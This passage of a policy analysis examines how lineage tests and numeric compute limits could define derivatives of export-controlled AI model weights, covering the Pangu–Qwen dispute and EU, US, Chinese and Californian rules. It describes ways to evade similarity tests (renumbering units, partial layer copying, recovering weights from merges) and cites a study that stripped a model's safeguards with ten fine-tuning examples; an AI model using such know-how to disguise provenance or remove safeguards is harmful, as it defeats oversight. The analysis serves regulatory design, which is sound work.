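Comparisons of outputs are more promising for distillation, but Nikolić and colleagues designed their test for lighter changes such as fine-tuning. The original developer can also plant a faint statistical signal in a model's outputs before anyone copies them. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) trained new models on such outputs and tested them for the signal, with 100 trials for each of two types of signal. The p-values set an upper limit on the false positive rate, and the paper's new type of signal separated the trained models from others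 better than an existing type did. The method cannot help with outputs that the developer released without a signal.

Deliberate alteration can weaken some lineage tests, so failure to find a relationship is weaker evidence than finding one.

### Two models with a common base

Vicuna 1.5 and Orca 2 were fine-tuned separately from Llama 2, so neither comes from the other. Zhu and colleagues' study counts them as a related pair, with a p-value of practically zero, because both trace back through Llama 2 to the same random initial weights. The researchers acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish two models with a common ancestor from a parent and its descendant, a problem that also arises with sister lines in plants.

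A high cutoff does not solve the problem. Suppose two developers each fine-tune the same base model, changing its weights by equal amounts in unrelated directions, and each new model has a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the base. The similarity between the two new models is then about 0.998. A model fine-tuned for longer could plausibly have exactly the same similarity to its parent.

If the base model is available, an examiner can subtract its weights from those of both models and compare only the changes. For the two separately trained models, the changes should have a cosine similarity near 0. If the second developer had instead started from the first developer's model and added an equally large, unrelated change, the similarity would be about 0.71, because the second model would contain all of the first one's changes. The comparison helps only if the examiner has identified the right base.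 Training on overlapping data can also produce similar changes, and the comparison does not show which model came first.

*Who Built This Model?* (2026) distinguishes models of independent origin, models from the same series and models with a shared base. It uses patterns in the weight matrices to detect both broad kinship and small differences from later training. Bin Adil and Aamir's program reports a tie when two candidates from one family fit almost equally well, as happens with two closely related versions of Mistral 7B.

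For controlled weights, the difference could decide whether someone broke the law. If a government controlled a fine-tuned version of an open model, anyone who had fine-tuned the same open model for another purpose would have very similar weights, even without access to the controlled ones.

### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025, the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which only some parts process each token. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on GitHub, a code-sharing website, that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had presented the model as its own work, trained from scratch.

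*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares how widely the weights vary in each layer of two models, rather than comparing individual weights. Each layer has four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output. The researchers calculated the standard deviation, or spread, of the weights in each matrix, which gave them four curves per model showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They put the curves on a common scale and calculated the correlation between the two models' curves, stretching the shorter curve when the models had different numbers of layers.

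The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Across 12 models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also checked four models known to derive from others, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had made from an ordinary one, and reported that each one's curves stayed close to its parent's.

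Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (*Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, Reuters report in The Star, 2025). Critics had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code (zhangxinyue, TMTPost, 2025). Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged referring to other developers' open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. The notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, but a developer can use another company's code to train new weights from a random start. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, according to The Decoder.

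How strongly a correlation of 0.927 suggests that one model comes from another depends on how unrelated models score. Yoon and colleagues found correlations from 0.4 to 0.9 within the Qwen family. Unless the Qwen models at the top of that range also inherited weights from one another, similar design and training can produce a value almost as high as Pangu's. In *LLM Fingerprint*, HonestAGI's reply to critics, the group conceded that some models may overlap in their value and output matrices. Those two matrices gave the highest correlations in the Pangu comparison. The average correlation for the query and key matrices alone is 0.90, no higher than the top of the Qwen range.

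An ordinary p-value for the correlation would not show whether one model comes from another either. It would test whether the true correlation is zero, but by HonestAGI's own figures, different models usually have correlations well above zero. Each curve also has only a few dozen points, which may not be independent because neighbouring layers may have similar values.

Bin Adil and Aamir quote the same range of 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models, but they took it from HonestAGI's paper, so their quoting it does not confirm it. Their program uses the curves as one of four comparisons. It made no false accusations in 107 unrelated pairings, but that result is for all four comparisons together and does not show how often the curves alone would lead to one.

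HonestAGI's better argument is that Pangu and Qwen are also similar in several other places, including the matrices outside the attention mechanism. But if similar design and training can cause all of these similarities, they are not independent evidence. Because Huawei published the weights, researchers can compare the two models' hidden units directly, with a test such as Zhu and colleagues' for models of different designs. Such a test would address the claim Huawei denied, that its model started from Alibaba's weights.

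## Numeric limits already used for modified AI models

Lawmakers have set several numeric limits for modified AI models. Most are amounts of computing power, counted in operations (single additions or multiplications), and some also include a cost in dollars. Unlike a plant cutoff, which measures how much of the original is left, these limits measure how much work went into a modification. They don't involve comparing weights the way a lineage test does.

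| Rule | Limit | Effect of exceeding it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (2025) | One third of the original training compute | The modifier is presumed to be a provider | In use |
| US export rule on weights (2025) | For models built on open ones, 2.5 × 10²⁵ further operations or 25% of the leading open model's total, whichever is higher | The new weights lose their exemption | Removed in November 2026 |
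| US content rule | 25% of a foreign product's value, or 10% for a few countries | US export law applies to the product | In force |
| China's draft export catalogue (2026) | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion weights or a "world-leading" level | Export needs a licence | Draft |
| California, SB 1047 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing over $10 million | The modifier takes on a developer's duties | Vetoed |
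| California, SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations, including later training | The model counts as a frontier model | In force |

### One third of the original compute in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting how it was trained. The duties are heavier if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when more than 10²⁵ operations were used in training. A company that fine-tunes another company's model may become a provider too.

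Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, anyone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), officials assess this case by case, but they generally presume a significant change if the modification used more than one third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes a stricter rule, under which modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third. A modification that uses little compute but makes a model much more capable could therefore meet the test in the guidelines but not the one in the FAQ.

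Suppose a developer trained a model with 300 billion weights on about 17 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per weight per token, this took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A second company trains the model further on 280 billion tokens of legal documents, which takes 5 × 10²³ operations. That is 1.7 per cent of the original compute and one-twentieth of the 10²⁵ limit. A thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, would finish the further training in about two weeks.

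Developers often keep their training compute secret. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, if the modifier doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. This fallback can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. If the original model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations and had no systemic risk, the legal fine-tune would use 10 per cent of the original compute and raise no presumption. Under the fallback, the same fine-tune would use 15 times the limit of 3.3 × 10²² operations.

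The Commission's earlier draft set a fixed limit of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, one third of the compute at which officials then proposed to treat a model as general-purpose, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines*. The legal fine-tune would have exceeded that limit more than 160 times over. The Commission later kept the one-third fraction but applied it to a different quantity, which exempted nearly all fine-tuning.

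Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the limit applies only to downstream companies. If the original developer does the same further training, the result still counts as the same model, however much compute it took. A downstream company that becomes a provider has duties only for its own modification. The Commission is using the number to divide paperwork between companies, and a modifier below the limit has done nothing wrong. Applying the same number to controlled weights would release almost every fine-tuned copy from control.

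### The American control on weights

In January 2025, the Commerce Department created the first American export control on model weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to anyone in any country. The bureau listed these weights under a new classification number, ECCN 4E091. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* gives the threshold for these models as 10²⁶ operations.

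The control did not cover published weights. According to the National Law Review, if a company trained an open model further and kept the result private, the new weights were also exempt unless the further training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the compute used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. The limit would have been 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations if that open model had taken 5 × 10²⁵, and would have risen to 5 × 10²⁵ if it had taken 2 × 10²⁶. The bureau also exempted any model trained with less compute than the leading open one, so the threshold for the whole control would have risen as developers published larger models.

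The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also controlled 4E091 weights produced at foreign facilities whose main equipment was itself under US export law, such as data centres full of advanced American chips. Under a note to the rule, these included weights "further trained or modified via post-training techniques". The control on foreign weights depended on the hardware, so they did not have to descend from an American model.

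Companies never had to comply with the rule, because two days before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the rule had "never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the bureau removed ECCN 4E091 and the related provision on foreign-made weights.

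### What the United States controls instead

The November rule requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if the data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the limit.

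That is low for training a leading model from scratch but ample for modifying one. At 40 per cent of full speed, 750 of these chips would complete the legal fine-tune in about 19 days. The rule may also be open to challenge. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had advised that renting out computing power was not an export. It adds that the bureau had supported a bill to extend its authority, which Congress has not passed.

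Commerce has also controlled individual models by name. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Two weeks later the department dropped the requirement for a list of approved recipients of Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had relaxed the controls, and the company restored global access to Fable 5. Bove (2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

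Commerce avoided choosing a number by naming the models, but that leaves room to argue about whether a fine-tuned copy is still the named model. The legal basis for the requirement was uncertain even for the original models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that handing over weights is probably an export of technology, but doubts that answering a foreigner's prompt is. According to the essay, Commerce would probably reply that access amounts to transfer because users can distil a model from its answers. The essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, yet the regulations do not treat giving the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

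As of December 2026, the United States has no general export control on model weights, though the Commerce Department can still try to impose a licence requirement on a particular company by letter.

### The older rule on American content

The de minimis rule in the American Export Administration Regulations is a long-standing numeric test for foreign products that contain American parts. A product generally falls outside the regulations if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 per cent of its value. A part is "controlled" if it would itself need a licence for the product's destination. The limit is 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries, and for some sensitive items any amount brings the product under the regulations. If a $1,000 German instrument contains $200 of controlled American parts, they make up 20 per cent of its value, so its maker could disregard the American rules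 when shipping it to most countries, but not when shipping it to Iran.

This test is closer than a compute limit to the idea of predominant derivation, because officials ask how much of the finished product came from the original source. However, they measure that share by price, and weights are hard to price in parts. If a developer fine-tunes an American model abroad and gives the result away, the American share of the price is undefined. No one can separate the American part and value it on its own either, because the further training adjusted the same weights. Since the repeal of ECCN 4E091, an American model's weights do not normally need an export licence, so there is usually no controlled content to count.

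Commerce does not always exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content. Holland & Knight note that companies cannot rely on the de minimis rule for foreign equipment containing advanced American chips if they have reason to know it will go to a data centre covered by the November rule.

### China's draft catalogue

China may soon have the broader control on weights. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of banned or restricted technology exports. According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), the proposal covers the core technology of a large model, including its weights and important checkpoints (copies saved during training), if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion weights or reaches a specified world-leading level.

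The limit on the number of weights differs from the others because anyone who has the model file can count them. Fine-tuning ordinarily leaves the number unchanged, as does averaging two models of the same design, so a 2-trillion-weight model modified in either way would still meet the criterion. A developer could get below the threshold by removing layers or distilling the model into a smaller one.

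The draft also sets a limit on training data content. China's data laws give special protection to "core" and "important" data, and the ministries would ban the export of models trained on core data and restrict the export of those trained on important data. A model trained on important data could escape this restriction if such data made up no more than 0.1 per cent, the model did not substantially advance core technology in the field concerned, its developer took the necessary security measures, and its outputs did not reproduce the data. For a fine-tuned model, the result would depend on the total used to calculate the percentage, since 0.1 per cent is 17 billion tokens of the 17 trillion behind the model in the earlier example, but only 10,000 tokens of a 10-million-token fine-tuning set.

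The law firm's mid-November article describes the catalogue as a draft whose bans and licences were not yet in force. Developers already had to register before licensing listed weights for use abroad, including under deals begun earlier. Some were also becoming more cautious about what they released. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

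### California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have set an explicit limit for fine-tuning. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. Lighter modifications would have produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have remained responsible for taking precautions against serious harm from it.

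The cost condition would have excluded more modifications as computing became cheaper. At two dollars per chip-hour, performing 3 × 10²⁵ operations on the chips in the earlier example would cost about $42 million. If the price of computing fell by more than about three quarters, the same modification would cost less than $10 million and no longer qualify. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing among other things that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

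A year later he signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026 and has no separate limit for fine-tuning. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model qualifies. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer unless it has used, or intends to use, that much computing power itself. Frontier developers must publish a report before releasing a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but the legislature set no number for "substantially".

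The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, explicitly covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. At the prices used above, that buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 4 per cent of the compute that defined a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, whose definition does not mention distillation. The June 2025 wording is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the act will cover distilled models when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

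### Licences that define a derivative by how it was made

Companies that publish weights under their own licences often define derivatives without a numeric limit. Google's terms for Gemma 3 define a derivative as a modification of Gemma, a work based on it, or any other model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". The last category explicitly includes distillation and training on synthetic data that Gemma produced. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required anyone who distributed a model trained on Llama's outputs to begin its name with "Llama".

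Under Google's terms for Gemma, a single further training step is enough to make a model a derivative. UPOV treats single-parent varieties similarly, since a mutant is predominantly derived no matter how many of its markers have changed. Google's definition also has a condition about purpose, which excludes a model whose training data happened to include web pages written by Gemma, because its developer was not trying to imitate Gemma.

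A government could adopt this kind of definition for controlled weights, and it would cover both cheap fine-tunes and distilled models. But someone would still have to prove what the developer did and, for distillation, why. Google's terms are also a contract, so they are less useful against someone who obtained the weights without accepting the terms.

### Changes that compute does not measure

A small amount of training can greatly change how a model behaves. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues largely removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Even a much larger fine-tuning run would fall below a compute limit. Fine-tuning the 300-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth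 of the original compute.

Merging takes even less compute, because averaging two models requires only a few operations per weight and no training. Someone could merge a controlled model with an open one in minutes and stay below every compute limit in the table except those that count the compute used to train the parent models.

Heavy further training does not make a model independent of its source. Lineage tests still connect Llemma to Llama 2, although its further training would exceed the EU's one-third compute limit if a single company had done it all as one modification. Compute may be a reasonable way to decide who should write the documentation, but it is a poor guide to whether a model still uses controlled weights.

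Compute is also difficult to verify afterwards. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include two methods of estimating it, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. The hardware method requires an examiner to know how many chips ran, for how long and how intensively. For the architecture method, the examiner can count the weights in the file but must also know how many tokens the developer trained the model on, which the file does not record. A company that expects an audit can keep training logs and cloud bills, but someone who fine-tunes stolen weights has good reason to destroy such records.

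## Setting a cutoff for derivatives of controlled model weights

Unlike a compute limit, a similarity cutoff would depend on the weights themselves, so an authority could apply it to any copy it obtained, even without training records. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for such a cutoff or compared one with the EDV rules. The closest work is *Models don't have passports* (2026), by Chang, Shah and colleagues from Cisco and VAIL, two companies that develop lineage tests. They write that similarity "could trigger further inquiry" but does not automatically establish prohibited ancestry, and they take no position on which restrictions governments should adopt.

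A regulator setting a cutoff would have to take the same steps as the seed industry, but would have reason to make different choices at several of them.

### Which models the control covers

In November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives urged a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems. According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, their investigation covered the American company Anysphere, which built the flagship model for its coding tool, Cursor, on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. Whether such a ban would cover Cursor's model depends on how its drafters define a derivative. A similarity figure could not answer that question, because nobody disputes that the model was built on Moonshot's.

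The plant categories suggest how a definition might treat each kind of model:

| Plant | Comparable model | What should decide coverage | Use of a similarity figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant or gene-edited plant | Fine-tuned or compressed copy | The fact of derivation | Evidence of parentage |
| Line from repeated backcrossing | Merged model | The fact of derivation, or one parent's share | Estimate of the share |
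| Look-alike bred from other plants | Model distilled into new random weights | How the developer used the original's outputs | Little, if it compares weights |

Like a mutant plant variety, a fine-tuned model has one parent, so a control can cover it regardless of how much further training it has had. The rescinded American rule took this approach to controlled weights produced abroad. The National Law Review explained that even quantizing them (storing each weight with fewer digits) did not change their status.

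Two published definitions also rely on the fact of derivation and set no numerical cutoff. Under Cisco's "Model Provenance Constitution", two models are related only if a causal chain of derivation of any length connects their trained weights. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), a proposal about the descendants of models that infringe copyright, comes closest to UPOV's wording. It calls a later model "principally derived" if its developer started from the infringing model's weights, merged them with another model's or distilled the infringing model.

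Merging is where plant law leaves room for a number. A regulator could do the same and cover a merged model only if, say, at least half of it came from the controlled one. But averaging can be undone. Let C be a controlled weight, O the corresponding weight in an open model, and α the controlled model's share. The merged weight is

M = αC + (1 − α)O

and anyone who has the open model and knows the share can calculate

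C = (M − (1 − α)O) / α

A rule that exempted merges with less than 50 per cent controlled weights would let an exporter send out nearly the whole controlled model inside a mixture that passed the test. A recipient who has the open model can subtract its contribution and recover the controlled weights. For example, if a merge is 10 per cent controlled model and 90 per cent open model, a controlled weight of 0.20 and an open weight of 0.30 produce a merged weight of 0.29. The recipient subtracts 0.27 and divides by 0.10 to get 0.20. Rounding limits this method, since at a share of 1 per cent any rounding error grows a hundredfold. Breeders cannot reconstruct an initial variety from a cross by arithmetic, so this problem never arose in plant law. Regulators should control every merge that includes controlled weights and use the share, if at all, to decide which cases to investigate first.

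Cisco's definition counts formal distillation as descent, although a distilled model may contain none of the original's weights. According to Chang and colleagues, the definition does not currently count training on synthetic data from another model. That distinction will be hard to maintain, because a developer can distil a model by training another one on its answers.

Other proposals avoid the problem by looking at the teacher model or at the developer's conduct. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes regulating a distilled model whenever its teacher exceeded the compute threshold, however little compute the distilled model itself took. A bill in Congress would direct the government to identify entities in China and Russia that improperly query American models to copy them, according to the Straits Times article *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying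 by Chinese firms*. Under either approach, an authority has to find out what the developer did, which a similarity figure cannot show, so distillation needs a separate rule.

### Fixing the measurement

The rule also has to name a metric. Raw cosine similarity, the simplest one, would be a mistake because anyone who holds a model can renumber its hidden units without changing its outputs. The similarity to the original then falls towards zero, because the metric compares weights that no longer correspond. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests with exact p-values fail against renumbering. Their test for models of different designs withstands it, because it first matches each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. A regulator who expects concealment should prefer that test, even though its p-values are not exact.

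The choice of layers to compare matters as much. Suppose a developer copies 8 of a controlled model's 32 layers and trains the other 24 from new random weights. If the copied layers have a cosine similarity of 1 and the rest about 0, the average is about 0.25, so a cutoff of 0.5 for the average would miss the copying. An authority that applied the cutoff to the best-matching layer would catch it. But testing 32 layers separately at a 1 per cent error rate gives an independent model about a 27.5 per cent chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99³²). The examiner can correct for this by dividing the permitted error rate by 32. Nikolić and colleagues warn of the same problem when an examiner tests one model against many possible parents.

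Finally, the authority has to identify the reference copy. This is easier than with seed, because a file can be copied exactly. The authority can record a hash, a short code calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a weight. It must also say which version it means, because a developer may keep a base model, several fine-tuned versions and compressed copies of each. If the control covers only a fine-tuned version of an open model, the examiner should compare the changes made to the open model as well as the complete weights.

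### Calibrating for each model family

A cutoff that separates related from unrelated models in one family may not do so in another, and each metric has its own scale. The regulator would need a separate cutoff for each combination of model family and metric, as maize breeders did for SSR and SNP markers. Unless the test gives reliable p-values, the regulator also has to measure pairs of models whose history it knows.

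A newly controlled model may have no known derivatives, especially if its developer has kept it secret. But the developer can make some by fine-tuning, compressing, pruning and merging copies, then measure how similar each is to the original. Smith noted in *The Future of Essentially Derived Variety (EDV) Status* that setting clear cutoffs for plants takes resource-intensive research on each crop. Making a test derivative of a model should usually take less time than breeding a maize line, but new model families appear far more often than new crops.

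Chang and colleagues' study shows what can happen without such calibration. They examined NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Alibaba's Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own. For each Nemotron model, they took the most similar models in a catalogue and calculated what share of them were Qwen models. VAIL's test compares outputs and used the 100 nearest models out of 1,159. Cisco's test compares weights and used the nearest 15 out of 184. The table gives the average share for each group, with the range in brackets:

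| Documented base weights | VAIL's test | Cisco's test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% (0–54%) | 20.9% (7–33%) |
| NVIDIA's own | 20.4% (1–38%) | 11.9% (7–33%) |
| Llama | 3.9% (0–18%) | 0.0% (0–0%) |

The average shares follow the documented ancestry in both tests, and chance is very unlikely to explain that order. But in Cisco's test, the shares for individual models built on Qwen have exactly the same range as those for models built on NVIDIA's own weights, so no cutoff could separate the two groups. The share describes a model's neighbours rather than its match with a named parent, and directly comparing two sets of weights should work better. The figures also depend on which models were in the catalogues in July and August 2026. Adding more Qwen models would raise the shares even if the Nemotron models stayed the same.

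Results for NVIDIA's own models also show why outputs and weights need separate cutoffs. Their average Qwen share was close to Qwen's share of the catalogue in Cisco's test (11.9 per cent against 12.0) but well above it in VAIL's (20.4 per cent against 14.9). NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to produce synthetic training data, which might explain the resemblance in outputs. Chang and colleagues caution that differences between catalogues or methods could also explain it.

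### A trigger for producing records

The seed industry's procedures suggest a two-stage design. The authority first screens models with a lineage test. The developer of any model above the cutoff must then produce training records, and only evidence of how the developer made the model, including those records, can establish a violation. This design is closer to UPOV's guidance than to China's rules, under which the similarity figure is decisive unless the accused breeder rebuts it.

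An example shows why a regulator should not copy China here. Suppose an authority screens 10,000 models, of which 20 really are derivatives of a controlled one. Its test detects 95 per cent of derivatives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Other models | About 100 | About 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | About 119 | About 9,881 | 10,000 |

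Only 19 of the 119 flags, or 16 per cent, are right. If every flag led to a ban, five out of six bans would fall on developers who had done nothing wrong. In general, if a proportion π of the models are derivatives, the test detects a proportion d of them and it wrongly flags a proportion f of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

To make 90 per cent of the flags right in this example, the authority would need a false positive rate of about 0.02 per cent. Alternatively, it could screen fewer models. If investigators already had grounds to suspect 100 models, including all 20 derivatives, the original test would flag 19 derivatives and on average 0.8 of the others, so 96 per cent of its flags would be right. Breeders usually test a rival's variety in this way, after noticing that it looks like their own.

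When a weight test produces extremely small p-values, models with a common base are a bigger worry than chance matches. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Qwen models are the base for roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Suppose that a controlled model is a fine-tuned version of a popular open model, and that 1,000 of the 10,000 models, including the 20 derivatives, descend from the same open model. A perfect test of common origin would flag all 1,000, but only 20 of them, or 2 per cent, would be derivatives of the controlled model. A stricter p-value would not help, because the other 980 do share an origin with the controlled model.

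Two recent methods could narrow the list of possible sources before anyone asks for records. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tries to determine which of two related models is the parent by using a third model from the same family as a witness and examining how far the changes in the models' weights overlap. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) produces a list of possible sources and limits the chance of omitting a true one to a chosen rate, such as 5 per cent. The guarantee covers only omissions, so the list may include models that are not sources. This suits screening because a wrongly included model can still be ruled out later, whereas an omitted one is not investigated further.

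In the second stage, a developer could provide the starting weights, copies saved during training, data logs and computing bills. An examiner could repeat a short stretch of training from one saved copy and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy. Cisco similarly accepts as proof official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the weights themselves (for example, with scripts that reproduce the derivation) or authoritative third-party analysis.

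Many honest developers would struggle to document their models' parentage. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (2026), which covers 191,375 repositories of compact or derived models on Hugging Face, describes records of parentage as scattered across papers, websites and documentation. Many records name only the model family or leave the reader to infer the parent from context. A regulator should therefore tell developers which records to keep, and from what date, before treating missing records as suspicious.

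Export law already addresses missing records. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters are expected under the November chip rule to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before going ahead. A control on weights could likewise require a company to wait before distributing a flagged model whose developer has no records. Punishing the developer should require stronger evidence, because missing records only weakly suggest theft.

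Cisco's definition treats two models as unrelated when the evidence is unclear, on the grounds that a false accusation does immediate damage, while other checks will catch a missed relationship. That is sensible for a licensing dispute, but a missed copy of controlled weights may spread before anyone makes those checks. As a compromise, the authority can resolve doubts against the developer at the first stage, when the only consequence is a request for records, and in the developer's favour at the second, when it considers a penalty.

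### Keeping the cutoff current

ISF planned to review its plant cutoffs every five years, which would be too slow for AI models. Cisco already expects to revise its definition to deal with models assembled from independently trained parts, training shared among several organisations, and synthetic data. *Technological Change and the Design of Plant Variety Protection Regimes* raises the possibility that technology will make intellectual property rules written for one industry obsolete. A cutoff written into a statute would be especially likely to become outdated. Lawmakers would therefore do better to put the definition in the law and the metric and cutoff in a dated technical annex.

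The authority could review the annex every year, and sooner if someone published a new way to hide a model's origin. For each review, it would need a stored collection of controlled models, known derivatives and independent models. It would retest them all to see whether the error rates had changed, and include both old and new models to tell whether the test or the models had caused the change. Examiners should record which version of the annex they used for each result, because a developer might pass one year and fail the next only because the authority had changed its metric.

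A new control also has to deal with derivatives that already exist. UPOV suggests that countries adopting the 1991 Act exempt derived varieties that were already common knowledge when the new law took effect. A regulator could likewise exempt models that anyone could already download, because nobody can recall every public copy. That reason would not justify exempting copies that had stayed private.

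### Arguments for a numeric cutoff

A published cutoff would let developers find out before release whether a model was likely to attract an inquiry. Without one, they may have to guess what the authority will object to. The National Law Review notes that the Commerce Department never published its June 2026 letter restricting Anthropic's models. But developers cannot measure a model's similarity to weights they aren't allowed to see. The authority could test models for them and disclose only whether each one passed. It would have to limit the number of attempts, because a thief could keep altering a stolen model and resubmitting it until it passed.

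Screening would also take little time or computing power. Cisco says that its tool runs on ordinary processors, recognises matching designs in milliseconds and stores the features it extracts for later use. The inquiries that follow would take far longer. If an expert needed two weeks for each of the 119 flagged models in the example, the work would take one person more than four and a half years, most of it spent on models with no connection to the controlled one. This workload is a reason to set a strict cutoff or screen a short list of suspects rather than search every public model.

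Supporters could also argue that a cutoff would deter misuse. A company that sells a model would know that the authority could compare it with controlled weights, and investors and customers might ask for a test result before paying. A cutoff would not deter a foreign intelligence service that stole a model for its own use and never released it, but it could make stolen weights less valuable to anyone who hoped to build a business on them, provided that someone could access and test the product's weights.

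### Arguments against one

Opponents could object that a cutoff of, say, 0.90 looks more exact than it is, because the score depends on the metric, the layers and the models used for calibration. A Dutch appeal court had similar doubts about the DNA markers in the gypsophila case. Examiners can answer part of this objection by calculating a margin of error and acting only when the whole margin lies above the cutoff, as the heather researchers did. But the margin includes only the uncertainty they have measured, so it would not show whether they had calibrated the cutoff on the wrong models.

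A second objection is that developers who know the metric will add noise, retrain selected layers or rearrange the weights until the score falls below the cutoff. The risk is greatest if a low score is enough to clear the model, as it normally is for a plant variety in China. In the two-stage design, a low score means only that this test gives the authority no reason to ask for records. The authority could still act on a witness's account, a leaked message or a sudden unexplained improvement in a company's models. It could also keep a second test secret.

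The most serious objection is that similarity does not track capability or danger. Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's safeguards with ten training examples, which would probably leave its weights almost unchanged. A distilled model may have the original's dangerous ability but hardly any similarity to it. Chang and colleagues add that descent shows only how a trait might have passed from one model to another, and that someone still has to test whether it did.

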